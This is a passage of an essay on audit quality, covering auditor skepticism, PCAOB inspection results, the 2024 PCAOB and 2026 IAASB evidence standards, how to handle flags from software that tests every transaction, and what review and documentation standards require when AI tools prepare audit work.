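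This is a bad way to reward skepticism, because most suspicions turn out to be wrong. If one oddity in ten is a real misstatement, an auditor who properly investigates all ten has to justify the extra hours spent on the other nine. A colleague who accepts the client's first explanation each time stays within budget, and may have moved to another client before anyone finds the misstatement. An experiment with a hypothetical subordinate leaves out much of what goes into a real annual review, but supervisors with real budgets would probably be no more forgiving.

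*An Analysis of Alleged Auditor Deficiencies in SEC Fraud Investigations* (Beasley, Carcello, Hermanson and colleagues, 2013) examined about 80 cases from 1998 to 2010 in which the SEC sanctioned auditors over fraudulent accounts. The SEC most commonly alleged that auditors had failed to gather enough good evidence, which it did in roughly three-quarters of the cases. It alleged too little skepticism in well over half.

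These are allegations in cases where the fraud had come out and the SEC had chosen to act. There is no comparison group of sound audits, so nobody can tell from these cases how often auditors show too little skepticism without consequences. Hindsight must also affect the judgment that an auditor was not skeptical enough, since accepting an explanation that seemed adequate at the time looks gullible once the company has collapsed.

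Audit firms use root cause analysis to try to establish why an audit deficiency happened. The PCAOB staff paper *Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gives examples of problems that deserve this analysis, including thin supervision, unrealistic budgets and overreliance on the prior year's approach. The staff do not say how common each one is.

The staff also warn that a checklist of causes biases a firm toward the causes on the list. A firm that ticks "insufficient review" will probably respond by asking for more review. In the staff's example, an acquisition audit was deficient partly because the partner relied heavily on a new senior manager, but also because key senior members of the team didn't know how to test the company's controls. Another sign-off from someone who also lacked that knowledge would not have helped. Some firms now also study audits that went well, which is a sensible way to check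 whether a supposed cause is just as common in good audits.

### What inspectors find

PCAOB inspections give the broadest public measure of how often audits fall short. The main figure is the Part I.A deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the firm, in the PCAOB's view, lacked sufficient appropriate evidence when it issued its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the results of the 2025 inspections of the six largest US firms, which the PCAOB published in August 2026. The table combines these figures with six-firm totals from the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) and, for the 2025 inspections, from the CAQ (2026).

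| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| All six combined | 34% | 26% | 13% |

The Big Four's combined rate was also 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025), so nearly all the improvement came in two years. Across all the firms the PCAOB inspects, the rate rose from 29% in 2020 to 46% in 2023, then fell to an estimated 39% in 2024.

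The rates do not describe all audits, because inspectors choose audits mainly by risk. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits. Inspectors chose 48 by risk and 12 at random, and a team that looks at particular topics chose the other four. The reviews covered only parts of each audit. The PCAOB says that its selection is not a representative sample, and that results are not necessarily comparable over time or between firms.

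The rate for all audits may be lower, since inspectors choose many audits by risk, but Deloitte's recent results are mixed. All of its deficient audits in 2024 and 2025 came from the risk-based group. In 2023, however, inspectors found deficiencies in 9 of the 42 audits they had chosen by risk and 3 of the other 14, which is 21% in both groups. The random group is also very small. If the 24 audits chosen at random in 2024 and 2025 are treated as one simple random sample, finding no deficiencies among them is compatible with a rate of up to 12%, and that assumes inspectors miss nothing.

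A deficiency also doesn't necessarily mean there was a misstatement, since an audit with too little evidence can still reach the right opinion. Inspectors often can't tell whether it did, because they have the auditor's file and the company's public disclosures but no direct access to the company's management or books. They are good at spotting a missing test or a sample that was too small, one of Deloitte's deficiencies in 2025. They would find it much harder to detect forgery in a complete file of matching documents from someone like Musica.

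It's unclear how much of the recent improvement is real. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and talent. To explain the 2024 results, PCAOB staff pointed to more in-person work, more training for junior staff, stronger national offices, and better supervision and review. These observations are encouraging for human review, but the staff didn't test which change mattered.

The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) offers a less flattering explanation for the fall in the Big Four's deficiency rate from 20% to 8% in 2025. It suggests that firms may have persuaded the PCAOB's board to drop some findings, but admits that this is speculation. The post calculates that continuing the earlier trend would have given a rate of 14% to 17%, and puts the odds that the fall was random at 1 in 14,000. It also notes that the SEC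 has replaced most of the board and cut its budget, and that the PCAOB issued no staff study to explain the improvement, though it had issued one a year earlier.

The calculation rules out luck reasonably well, but it can't distinguish better audits from gentler inspections or a different choice of audits. The published reports don't settle the question either. International results give some reason for caution. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that, in a survey of regulators from 52 jurisdictions, the number of inspected listed-company audits with at least one finding has risen since 2022. Inspections by members of IFIAR, the international forum of audit regulators, differ from the PCAOB's, so both trends could be real.

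### How well the remedies have worked

Direct confirmation, the remedy from 1939, works when the auditor reaches a source that the client doesn't control. Wirecard is an example of both how confirmation can fail and how quickly it can succeed. The PCAOB has since replaced its confirmation standard for fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The new standard covers cash as well as money owed by customers. The 2025 inspections looked mostly at accounts for 2024, so they can't be used to judge whether the new standard helps.

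Dated sign-offs do less to prevent bad work than one might hope, as KPMG's file and Borgers' files were full of them. They are more useful in a later investigation, because they commit a named person to a claim that an investigator can test. Three approvals within seconds are strong evidence against the person who arranged them. But by the time the SEC acted, investors had been relying on Borgers' work for years.

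The effect of engagement quality review is hard to measure because every US public company audit is supposed to have one, so researchers have no comparable group without it. A reviewer who doesn't look at the invoices themselves is unlikely to spot a false one.

There is better evidence for outside inspection. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, studied foreign auditors of US-listed companies. He compared those the PCAOB could inspect with those in countries whose governments kept its inspectors out. The auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The prospect of inspection seems to make auditors more willing to report bad news.

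Inspectors also depend on the audit file, and auditors have deceived them. The FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG and others in connection with Regenersis & Carillion audits* reports that a tribunal found misconduct after people at KPMG gave FRC inspectors false and misleading information and documents. The inspectors were reviewing two audits, including Carillion's for 2016. Inspection can also be slow to stop a bad firm. PCAOB staff list BF Borgers among the firms they inspected in 2023, but the SEC did not shut it down until May 2024.

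### Which causes carry over to AI output

The McKesson problem applies almost completely to AI-processed evidence, even when the client is honest. If an AI tool extracts terms from 4,000 contracts into a table and then summarizes them, the summary and the table will agree whether or not the tool read the contracts correctly. A reviewer who compares only those two is in the same position as the auditors who matched Musica's invoices to his stock lists. To find extraction errors, she has to check the tool's output against the contracts or something else the tool didn't write.

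Time pressure and the way supervisors judge skepticism affect reviewers whether a person or a tool prepared the work. Time pressure may get worse with AI, because a firm that buys a tool to save hours will want to budget fewer of them, and rereading contracts the tool has supposedly read is an obvious thing to cut. A senior who spends a day checking a tool's work and finds it correct has to justify that day to her supervisor, and she may check less next time.

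Carillion is a more mixed case. KPMG's auditors had a valuable client to please, whereas a reviewer has no such relationship with software and may find it easier to reject a tool's answer than a finance director's. But the client is still part of the audit. If management's forecast is too optimistic, an accurate summary of it will be too, and the summary's neutral prose won't convey the hesitations a junior auditor might have noticed in a meeting. The reviewer still has to decide whether £50.1 million is enough when the file contains exposures of more than £600 million.

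The deception at BF Borgers depended on an owner who was willing to lie. AI would not create that willingness, but it could make the lie harder to spot. Borgers' staff reused old workpapers, leaving files that were identical except for the dates. A language model could write a new description of the same imaginary meeting every year. Comparing files would then reveal much less, and an investigator would have to look for evidence elsewhere, such as in calendars, access logs and the client's memory of whether anyone called.

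The analogy is weakest for unintended errors. Musica could anticipate what his auditors would ask for and produce it, but a tool that misreads a return clause is not adapting to the reviewer. The auditor can also run the tool again, or give it contracts with known answers and count its mistakes, which she could never have done with Musica and would rarely do with a junior. But a manager who doubts a junior's work can ask the junior what she did, and knows from past audits how careful she is. A tool's explanation of its own work does not offer the same reassurance.

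## When software tests every transaction, what must a person still examine?

Software can compare all 400,000 of the invented company's invoices with shipping and payment records, so the auditor has to choose which results to look into rather than which invoices to test. Suppose 400 of the invoices, or 0.1%, are misstated, and the software flags 90% of those and 2% of the correct ones.

That gives her 8,352 flagged items, of which 360, or about one in 23, are real errors. Another 40 misstated invoices go unflagged. At ten minutes a flag, a junior would need about 1,390 hours, or 35 working weeks, to investigate all the flags.

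The auditor can change these numbers by changing the tool's settings. The table compares the setting above with two others. All the rates are invented.

| Setting | Misstated invoices flagged | Correct invoices wrongly flagged | Total flags | Hours to investigate | Misstated invoices left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (catches 97%, wrongly flags 5%) | 388 | 19,980 | 20,368 | 3,395 | 12 |
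| Medium (catches 90%, wrongly flags 2%) | 360 | 7,992 | 8,352 | 1,392 | 40 |
| Strict (catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.2%) | 240 | 799 | 1,039 | 173 | 160 |

A team with 200 hours available will prefer the strict setting. In this case it would do no harm, because 160 average invoices total only $80,000, far below the tolerable misstatement of $4 million, even if every one is fictitious. But the auditor doesn't know the error rate when she chooses the setting, and probably doesn't know the tool's catch rate either.

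A material problem produces a very different set of flags. If 8,000 average invoices were fictitious, enough to reach $4 million, the medium setting would flag 7,200 of them along with 7,840 correct ones, so nearly half the flagged invoices would be fictitious. A junior who opened 50 flags at random would expect to find about 24 false invoices, compared with about two when the error rate is 0.1%. She can learn a lot in a day or so without opening every flag.

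This works only if the tool can flag the kind of error the company has. A catch rate of 90% is an average, and the tool might flag every invoice without a shipping record but none with a forged one. If all 8,000 false invoices came with forged records, the junior would find nothing wrong with her 50 flags.

### Why the PCAOB changed its evidence rules

The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) followed a research project that began in 2017. The project found that auditors used technology-assisted analysis mainly to identify risks, for example by searching all of a company's sales for unusual customers or locations. Some auditors had also begun to use it as evidence that an account was correct, mostly for revenue and receivables, inventory, journal entries, expected credit losses and investments.

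PCAOB staff reported from the 2020, 2021 and 2022 inspections that some auditors had not properly evaluated whether the information they got from the company was relevant and reliable. Others had not properly evaluated the items their analysis identified. The PCAOB's investor advisers also worried that auditors who used the technology would rely too much on the company's own data.

At the same time, some auditors were avoiding the tools because they weren't sure how the regulator would treat the results. The Board therefore wanted to make careless use harder without discouraging careful use. An investor group suggested that the Board consider requiring certain kinds of tools, but the Board left the choice to auditors.

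The amendments apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so 2026 is the first year covered for companies that report by calendar year. The PCAOB had proposed an earlier date, and several of the larger firms asked for more time to update their methods and train staff. If the PCAOB keeps to its recent timetable, it will do most of its inspections of 2026 audits in 2027 and publish the results in 2028, so it will be a while before anyone can tell whether the amendments have reduced the failures that prompted them.

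### Investigating the flags

Paragraph .49 of AS 2301, the PCAOB's standard on how auditors respond to risk, is the most direct rule about flagged items. When a test of details identifies items that need further investigation, the auditor should determine whether those items, individually or together, indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the company's controls.

The part about controls matters even if the flagged sale is genuine. Suppose the tool flags an invoice with no shipping record, and the junior finds that a salesman delivered the goods in his own car. The revenue is correct, but if the company's system is supposed to block invoices without a shipping record, someone got around it, and an invoice for goods that were never delivered could get through the same way.

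Several commenters asked the PCAOB whether auditors had to test every flagged item or could test a sample. The PCAOB did not prescribe either, and requires only that the work on the flags, together with the other evidence, be enough to meet the objective of the test. An auditor with 8,352 flags can reasonably read this as permission to sample them, but she would then have to follow the sampling standard and project any errors she finds to the rest of the flags. She can't do that if she opens only the flags with the highest scores or the ones that look easiest to explain.

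The auditor can also deal with flagged items in groups. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who finds that differences between invoices and payments come from changes in exchange rates. If the contracts allow for those differences and the company has accounted for them properly, the auditor may be able to test them together. Unrelated items may not be suitable for group testing.

Grouping could save most of the 1,390 hours in the invented audit, but a reviewer could then dismiss a real misstatement along with thousands of false alarms. Suppose 5,000 flags arise because the carrier's computer uses a different time zone, which makes goods shipped late in the evening appear to have left the next day. The junior checks the explanation on a few dozen invoices and clears the whole group. But an invoice that the company recorded on 31 December for goods it shipped on 1 January looks the same,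 and that revenue may belong to the following year.

The company bills about $550,000 a day, so recording a week of January's sales early would come close to tolerable misstatement. The junior should check the invoices near the year-end separately from the rest of the group. She will know to do this only if she considers which real error could produce the same flag as the harmless explanation.

The harmless explanation for a flagged item often comes from the company. The PCAOB's 2023 proposal included a note that auditors should obtain evidence before accepting management's answers about flagged items. The Board removed it because, under its existing standards, asking questions does not provide enough evidence on its own. Removing the note avoids repetition, but I would have kept it because auditors will consult the rule when they have thousands of flags to clear and a finance department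 offering to explain them.

### Whether a software run counts as a test of details

How a software run is classified affects how much an auditor can rely on it. Paragraph .10 of AS 2301 divides the procedures that respond to a risk into tests of controls and substantive procedures. Substantive procedures look for misstatements directly and are either tests of details or substantive analytical procedures. For a significant risk, including any risk of fraud, the auditor must perform tests of details, so a run that counts only as an analytical procedure is not enough.

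So if the auditor treats false revenue as a fraud risk, she needs to know which of her software runs count as tests of details. Paragraph .48 describes such a test as performing procedures on "items included in an account or disclosure", such as the date, amount or contractual terms of a transaction. The procedures must suit the test's objective, and the auditor must apply them to each item she selects.

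The proposal had gone further and contrasted tests of details with analytical procedures, which it said generally do not evaluate individual items. Commenters objected that software can now perform both kinds of procedure at once, for example by estimating the right amount for every invoice, adding up the estimates and comparing the total with the company's revenue. Some wanted the PCAOB to drop the categories and ask only whether the evidence was good enough.

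The Board dropped the contrast but kept the categories. Its research had found no analytical procedure that would by itself provide enough evidence about a significant risk, and the commenters hadn't offered one. That is a fair reason to keep the requirement, though auditors still have to decide the borderline cases.

In the invented audit, comparing the quantity on each invoice with the quantity shipped looks like a test of details, because it checks a fact about each sale. A machine-learning score for how unusual each invoice is would be harder to classify. The software has processed every invoice, but a low score does not confirm an invoice's date, amount or terms. The score seems better suited to choosing invoices for a person to test.

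An auditor may also use one analysis for two purposes. The PCAOB describes an analysis of a company's purchasing that does this. It shows how much the company paid to new suppliers, which helps to identify risks, and it matches each payment with an approved order and an invoice, which tests the payments. Under paragraph .14 of AS 1105, the auditor should achieve each objective. If the analysis achieves only one, she has to do something else to achieve the other.

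The proposal would have required auditors to design the procedure for each purpose. Commenters pointed out that people often discover what an analysis is good for only after they have run it, and the Board removed the reference to design. The change reflects how people work, but it also makes it easier to reclassify a risk assessment as a test after seeing a favorable result. Suppose the team scores all 400,000 invoices in September to assess risk and finds nothing unusual. In January, someone short of time proposes counting that run as evidence that the sales took place. A reviewer should ask what data the run compared and whether it would have revealed a false sale. The PCAOB expects the workpaper to show each purpose and how the auditor achieved it, so the reviewer has a record to check.

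### Where the data came from

When software matches invoices with shipping and payment records, the result can be no more reliable than those records, and the company usually supplies all three. A person therefore has to examine the data before relying on the match. The other amendments to AS 1105 are mostly about that examination.

Paragraph .10 covers information the company produced itself, such as the list of invoices. The auditor must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to ensure that it is. She must also evaluate whether it is precise and detailed enough for her purpose. If an export from the company's system drops 5,000 invoices, the software will report on the remaining 395,000 without flagging the omission. Comparing the list's total with the revenue in the accounts takes a few minutes and would normally reveal the gap.

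The 2024 changes to paragraphs .08 and .10 put more emphasis on controls over information technology. These include general controls, such as limits on who can change a program or edit a database, and automated controls within a program, such as a block on invoices without a shipping record. Paragraph .08 now states that electronic information is more reliable when these controls work, whether the company produced the information or received it from someone else. Paragraph .15, on examining records, states that the evidence an auditor gets from a paper or electronic record depends on where the record came from.

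Shipping documents and cash receipts come from carriers and banks, but they often reach the auditor through the company. They can look like outside evidence even though the company could have edited them. The new paragraph .10A covers this situation, and in the invented audit it applies to two of the three files the software compares.

Paragraph .10A requires the auditor to understand where the company got the information and what it did to it. She must then test either whether the company modified the information or the controls over receiving, keeping and processing it. To check for changes, she could compare some of the shipping records with the carrier's originals or get the same records directly from the carrier. Converting European dates to the American format is harmless, but altering a quantity or deleting a customer name can make the information unreliable.

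This is a good rule for full-population testing because a single altered file can make every match unreliable. A junior who checked 150 invoices against paper shipping records would have had 150 chances to notice something odd about a document. Software that compares two columns of numbers doesn't examine the documents, so a person needs to check the data in those columns.

But testing for modifications by the company won't catch false shipping records that an outside accomplice sends and the company files unchanged, because they will match the originals. Philip Musica used documents of this sort at McKesson & Robbins, in the names of imaginary suppliers. Under .10A, the auditor's best chance of catching him would be the requirement to understand the source, if she took it seriously enough to find out whether the suppliers existed.

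Auditors worried about how much testing .10A would require, and the SEC encouraged the PCAOB to issue guidance. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) relaxed the rule in practice. In its inspections and enforcement, the PCAOB will not treat skipping the separate testing as a violation if the auditor concludes that there is "no more than a remote possibility" that someone modified the information in a way that makes it unreliable. She must base this conclusion on the risk of misstatement, the importance of the information to her audit and the results of her other procedures.

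The statement did not change the standard's text, and it promised examples from the PCAOB's Office of the Chief Auditor. Less checking is sensible for minor information. For example, an auditor who uses a published interest rate to check a small loan balance does not need to investigate how the company downloaded the rate.

Skipping the test would be much harder to justify for the shipping file in the invented audit, because the whole comparison depends on that file. The auditor's understanding of the company's process also comes largely from the company, and someone who alters shipping records will not mention it in a walkthrough. A reviewer who sees the word "remote" in a workpaper should ask what evidence the team had for it beyond a description of how the process is supposed to work.

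### The IAASB's drafts

The IAASB has been trying to update its evidence standard since 2019. The board approved a draft, *Proposed International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 500 (Revised), Audit Evidence*, in September 2022 and took comments until April 2023, but the draft never became a final standard. According to the IAASB's *Audit Evidence and Risk Response*, the board merged its work up to March 2024 into a larger project that also covers ISA 330, on responses to risk, and ISA 520, on analytical procedures.

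One complaint about the 2022 draft concerned its terms for technology, including "automated tools and techniques". The IAASB's *Technology Catalog of Issues* (2026) lists this issue as a high priority and assigns it to the new project. The new drafts replace the phrase with "technological tools".

The IAASB unanimously approved the three new drafts in June 2026 (*Latest On Our Projects*, 2026) and released them on 5 August (IAASB, 2026). Comments close on 15 December. The board is targeting late 2027 for the final standards (*Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026) and proposes that they take effect at least 18 months later. For companies that report by calendar year, the first audits under the new standards would probably cover 2030, four years after the PCAOB's amendments began to apply.

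The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) explains that the board chose principles over rules for particular technologies because technology changes so fast. A standard that would take effect around 2030 should not depend on how the tools of 2026 work. The drawback is that an auditor with 8,352 flags gets general advice, although the draft of ISA 500 has an appendix on applying its requirements when using technological tools.

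The draft also changes the definition of audit evidence. The AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper for Australian auditors, explains that information would become evidence only after the auditor had applied audit procedures to it. The PCAOB's looser definition covers all the information an auditor uses to reach her conclusions. Under the IAASB's version, a downloaded file of 400,000 invoices is not yet evidence. Running software on the file could make it evidence, but what it is evidence of would depend on what the software did.

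Auditors would also have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, while the current standard only requires them to consider both. The draft lists five attributes of reliability: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. The auditor would judge which ones matter for a given procedure. For the shipping file, authenticity and completeness seem the obvious ones. She would then have to test the company's controls over the information or perform other procedures to support her view of its reliability.

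The drafts and the PCAOB treat outside information differently. Once a company has processed a carrier's records into its own system, the draft of ISA 500 groups them with information the company produces, so the auditor must consider their accuracy and completeness. The PCAOB has a separate paragraph for such records, but the practical result may be similar, since both approaches stop an auditor from treating a file as independent just because a carrier created it.

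The IAASB also proposes to delete a line about accepting records and documents as genuine from ISA 200, its standard on auditors' overall objectives. Auditors would still not have to consider the authenticity of every document, which would be impractical with 400,000 shipping records, so the change would add little work. But they could no longer use the line as an excuse for accepting a record without question.

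The most consequential change is in the draft of ISA 330. Auditors must currently perform substantive procedures on every material account, even if they consider the risk of misstatement low. The IAASB proposes to remove this requirement, so an auditor could in some cases rely entirely on tests of the company's controls if a risk is neither significant nor near the top of the scale. The PCAOB requires substantive procedures for every significant account, however good the controls seem, so the two sets of standards would diverge.

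I think this change is risky, because the current rule protects against a wrong risk assessment. If software checks an account and finds nothing unusual, the auditor may rate the risk low, but she still has to look for misstatements in that account. Under the proposed rule, a misleading software result in September could mean that nobody looks for them in January. As partial protection, the IAASB proposes requiring the auditor to step back at the end of her work and evaluate whether she has enough good evidence about the risks she assessed. But this would not help much with a risk she failed to recognize.

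The draft of ISA 330 also defines substantive procedures to include tests of details and analytical procedures but leaves room for other kinds, so that auditors can adopt new techniques. A method of scoring invoices that fits neither category could one day qualify as a substantive procedure on its own. For a significant risk, though, the IAASB would still require tests of details if the auditor relies only on substantive procedures. The PCAOB is stricter and requires tests of details for every significant risk, even if the auditor also tests controls.

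Under the draft of ISA 520, an auditor using a substantive analytical procedure must form an expectation precise enough to detect a misstatement. She must also set a limit on the difference she will accept without investigating. That limit can't exceed performance materiality, which has much the same role as tolerable misstatement. In the invented audit, she might estimate revenue from units shipped and prices, then investigate if the company's figure differed by more than $3 million. This gives her a clear rule for differences in dollars, but not for where to set the cut-off for a risk score, which isn't an amount of money.

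The AUASB's summary of the main changes does not mention automation bias. The closest thing is a requirement in the draft of ISA 330 that auditors' responses to risk must not favor evidence that supports the company's figures or exclude evidence that contradicts them. A team that set its tool to avoid flagging inconvenient items would break this rule, but a reviewer who trusted the tool might not realize that she was favoring any evidence.

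### What an unflagged invoice proves

In the hypothetical audit, the tool leaves 391,648 invoices unflagged. The company wants to stop paying for further work on them. The auditor wants to count them as tested and correct, but the standards do not clearly allow her to.

MindBridge, a company whose software gives every transaction a risk score, told the PCAOB in a letter about the board's priorities for 2026 to 2030 that the 2024 amendments left open how auditors should set the score above which they investigate, and what a score below that threshold is worth as evidence. MindBridge sells the scores, so it would benefit if the PCAOB accepted them more readily, but what the PCAOB wrote mostly supports its claims.

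MindBridge is largely right about the value of a clean result. Commenters asked the PCAOB what an auditor should conclude if software compared invoiced and shipped quantities for an entire population and found nothing to investigate. The PCAOB replied that it could not specify scenarios that would provide sufficient appropriate evidence, because facts and circumstances vary.

However, the PCAOB gave an example that MindBridge left out of its letter. After matching the company's own invoice and shipping data, the auditor may also need to examine a sample of information that the company received from outside, such as customers' orders and cash receipts. The example isn't a rule, but it shows that a perfect match within the company's data may not be enough.

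Under paragraph .50 of AS 2301, an auditor who selects specific items for testing should determine whether there is a reasonable possibility that the remaining items contain a material misstatement. If there is, she has to perform substantive procedures on them as well. Suppose she uses risk scores to pick 600 of 400,000 invoices and tests only those. She should still make this determination for the other 399,400, even if their scores are low.

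It is less clear whether .50 applies if the auditor says that the software tested all 400,000 invoices, because she has then selected every item and has no remaining items to consider. That possible exemption gives auditors a reason to describe scoring as testing. A reviewer should look at what the software did to the unflagged invoices. If it compared each quantity with a shipping record, it tested that fact for every invoice. If it only ranked the invoices by how unusual they looked, the team has selected some of them for testing, even if it documented the ranking as a test of all of them.

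MindBridge is also right that the amendments don't explain how to set the cut-off for a score. The PCAOB's examples are simple criteria such as sales above a certain amount, transactions that certain people processed, and shipping dates that don't match the invoice. An auditor can explain each of these in a sentence, but would find it much harder to explain why an invoice scoring 81 needs investigation and one scoring 79 doesn't.

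MindBridge wants guidance requiring auditors to set the cut-off before they see the results, link it to the risk they are testing for and document it. This is a good idea, though it would make work harder for some of MindBridge's own customers. A team that sees 8,352 flags and has 200 hours left will be tempted to raise the cut-off until about 1,200 remain. The final workpaper would show a cut-off and a list of fully investigated flags, and the reviewer would have no way of knowing that the software had originally raised 8,352.

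Other parts of the letter are less convincing. MindBridge says that firms doing essentially the same work get different results depending on which inspectors review the file, but it gives no examples. It also complains that firms waste effort by running its kind of software alongside their old manual procedures. Some of that effort probably is wasted, but a firm that tests the same invoices both ways can find out which errors the software misses, and it should want to know that before giving up the manual test.

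The IAASB's non-binding guidance *Addressing Exceptions & Performance Materiality When Using ATT* (2023) says that auditors need not investigate the tool's result further for items that do not indicate a misstatement or a failed control. But they still need sufficient appropriate evidence about the whole population, including those items, so they may have to check an unflagged invoice for something the tool did not test.

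This seems right, and an error that the tool is bound to miss makes it clearer. Matching tools usually ignore small differences because they would otherwise flag every rounding error. Suppose the tool in the invented audit ignores differences of less than $25 between an invoice and the customer's order, and a wrong price file has added $12 to every invoice. The tool flags none of them, and revenue is overstated by $4.8 million, which is more than the auditor can tolerate.

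The software could find this error by adding up the differences on all 400,000 invoices, including those too small to flag. But a person has to ask for that total, which means she has to know that the tool ignores small differences and see why that could matter. Investigating the flagged items more carefully would not help her find the error.

Other errors can't appear in the comparison, so rechecking matching invoices wouldn't reveal them. The auditor needs the contracts to find a right of return that should have delayed the revenue, and the shipping records to find a sale that the company never recorded.

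Sampling the unflagged invoices reveals little about the tool's catch rate. If 40 of the 391,648 unflagged invoices are misstated, a random sample of 150 has only about a 1.5% chance of including even one. The auditor would almost certainly find no errors, whether the tool had missed 40 out of 400 misstated invoices or 40 out of 50. To estimate the catch rate, she has to give the tool invoices with known errors and count how many it flags. Even then, she learns only about the kinds of error she thought to include.

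A sample of unflagged invoices is more useful as a second, independent test of revenue. The auditor can compare the sampled invoices with evidence the tool didn't process, such as confirmations from customers, so she could catch a false sale even if its shipping records were forged. The more she trusts the tool, the fewer invoices she needs. Under the PCAOB's risk model, she can cut her sample from 150 invoices to 35 if she thinks there is a 10% chance that the tool and the people investigating its flags would miss a material misstatement, and no other check would catch it. If she thinks the chance is 50%, she needs 116.

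Trusting the tool would therefore save her a lot of work, which gives her an incentive to write down 10%. Her reviewer should ask where that number came from. A test with known errors would be decent support for it, as long as the test included the kind of fraud she is worried about. Processing all 400,000 invoices doesn't support the number, because the tool would have processed them all even if its shipping file had been forged.

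## What do the standards require of the person who reviews AI output?

A reviewer who asks where a colleague's 10% figure came from is doing what auditing standards require. It is less clear how much further she must go, because the standards were written for reviewing the work of a less experienced auditor.

Suppose the AI tool in the invented audit reads the 4,000 customer contracts, fills in the table of terms and drafts a workpaper concluding that the contracts support the recorded revenue. The junior who started the tool signs as preparer, and the senior reads the workpaper and signs as reviewer. Four duties apply to these two, their partner and their firm.

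| Duty | PCAOB standard | IAASB standard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising and reviewing the work | AS 1201 | ISA 220 (Revised) |
| Recording who did it and who reviewed it | AS 1215 | ISA 230 |
| The partner's responsibility | AS 1000, AS 1201 | ISA 220 (Revised) |
| The firm's control of its tools | QC 1000 | ISQM 1 |

ISA 220 (Revised) covers quality in a single audit, while ISQM 1 and, in the US, QC 1000 cover the firm's whole system for managing quality.

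### Reviewing work that no person did

AS 1201 covers the supervision of "engagement team members", and the PCAOB's definition of the team includes only people. The IAASB similarly defines the team as partners, staff and other individuals who perform audit procedures. Under both definitions, a junior auditor who uses an AI tool is the preparer, and the tool is something the junior used, like a spreadsheet, rather than a member of the team.

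One advantage of this reading is that nobody can blame the software. Some firms also understood the rules this way when PCAOB staff asked. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024) describes conversations with companies and with audit firms, mainly larger ones, that together audited most of the US market by value. Some of the firms said that a person who uses generative AI is still responsible for the results and the documentation, and that supervisors should review the work as diligently as if it had been done without AI.

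That was a reasonable policy in 2024, when firms mostly used generative AI to draft administrative documents and search their own guidance, and some did not allow it in audit procedures. A reviewer can judge an AI-drafted memo much as she would a colleague's.

The policy works less well for the 4,000 contracts, because how much checking counts as diligent depends on who did the work. AS 1201 lists the "knowledge, skill, and ability" of each team member as one factor, so a senior may reasonably check a careful junior's work less than a new junior's. But the junior's care has little effect on the accuracy of a table the tool filled in, unless the junior reread some of the contracts before the senior's review.

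Under AS 1201, supervisors should also direct team members to bring significant issues to them. A junior who is puzzled by a clause in contract 812 will usually mention it. The tool may fill in row 812 like the other 3,999, so the senior doesn't get the warning a junior would usually give her.

ISA 220 (Revised) fits AI output somewhat better because it requires the partner to adapt supervision and review to the resources available to the team, including technology. A partner who ordered the same review for a new contract-reading tool's output as for an experienced colleague's work would find it hard to justify under that requirement.

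The standard also mentions automation bias, but only in its application material, which explains the requirements without adding to them. One suggested remedy is to alert the team to situations where bias is more likely. This takes little effort, but a warning doesn't help a senior see a clause that the table leaves out. The PCAOB's AS 1000 directs auditors in general terms to consider their own potential bias.

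The IAASB's *Technology Catalog of Issues Proposed Actions* (2025) points out that ISA 220 (Revised) also describes how technology can strengthen skepticism by letting auditors evaluate more data and challenge management more effectively. The same tool can strengthen or weaken skepticism, depending on what it shows the reviewer. A list of 40 contracts with unusual terms gives the senior something to ask the finance director about, but she has a reason to move on if every cell in a column reads "none".

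A sign-off alone is not enough if the contracts matter to revenue. AS 1201 requires the senior to judge whether the results support the conclusion, and she can't do that by comparing the tool's summary with the tool's table. But it is hard to prove that she did nothing more. Neither standard sets a number of contracts to reopen, so an inspector who suspects that she signed without reviewing the work has to look at what the file records.

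### What the file must record

Both documentation standards require the file to be clear enough that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit can understand what the team did, found and concluded. They also require the file to identify who performed the work, who reviewed it and when.

It used to be easy to say "who performed the work." In the invented audit, the file names the junior, whose signature looks the same whether they spent a day comparing the tool's table with contracts or ten seconds starting the tool. AS 1215 requires the documentation to "clearly demonstrate that the work was in fact performed," and a language model's draft doesn't demonstrate that, however fluent it is.

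The experienced auditor also needs to know what the tool did. Nobody can repeat a January procedure in June to see how it worked if the vendor has since updated the tool, or if the tool gives different answers to the same question. *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that Anita Doutt, then the SEC's acting deputy chief accountant for professional practice, named the ability to retrace an algorithm's steps as a key safeguard. In 2024, PCAOB staff heard that some firms were designing their tools to record the source data behind each output.

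To pass the test, a file would probably need to include the version of the tool, the instructions it received, the list of contracts it read and the table before anyone edited it. Neither standard lists these items, but they follow fairly naturally from the general test, since an outsider who lacks them can't tell what procedure the team carried out. The reviewer can also compare the original table with the final one. If 30 cells differ, somebody must have found 30 things to correct, and the reviewer can ask what those errors had in common. If no cells differ, either the tool made no errors or nobody corrected them.

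ISA 230 goes further than AS 1215 in one respect. It requires the file to show not only who reviewed the work and when, but also the "extent of such review." Compare two entries that the senior might make on 14 January:

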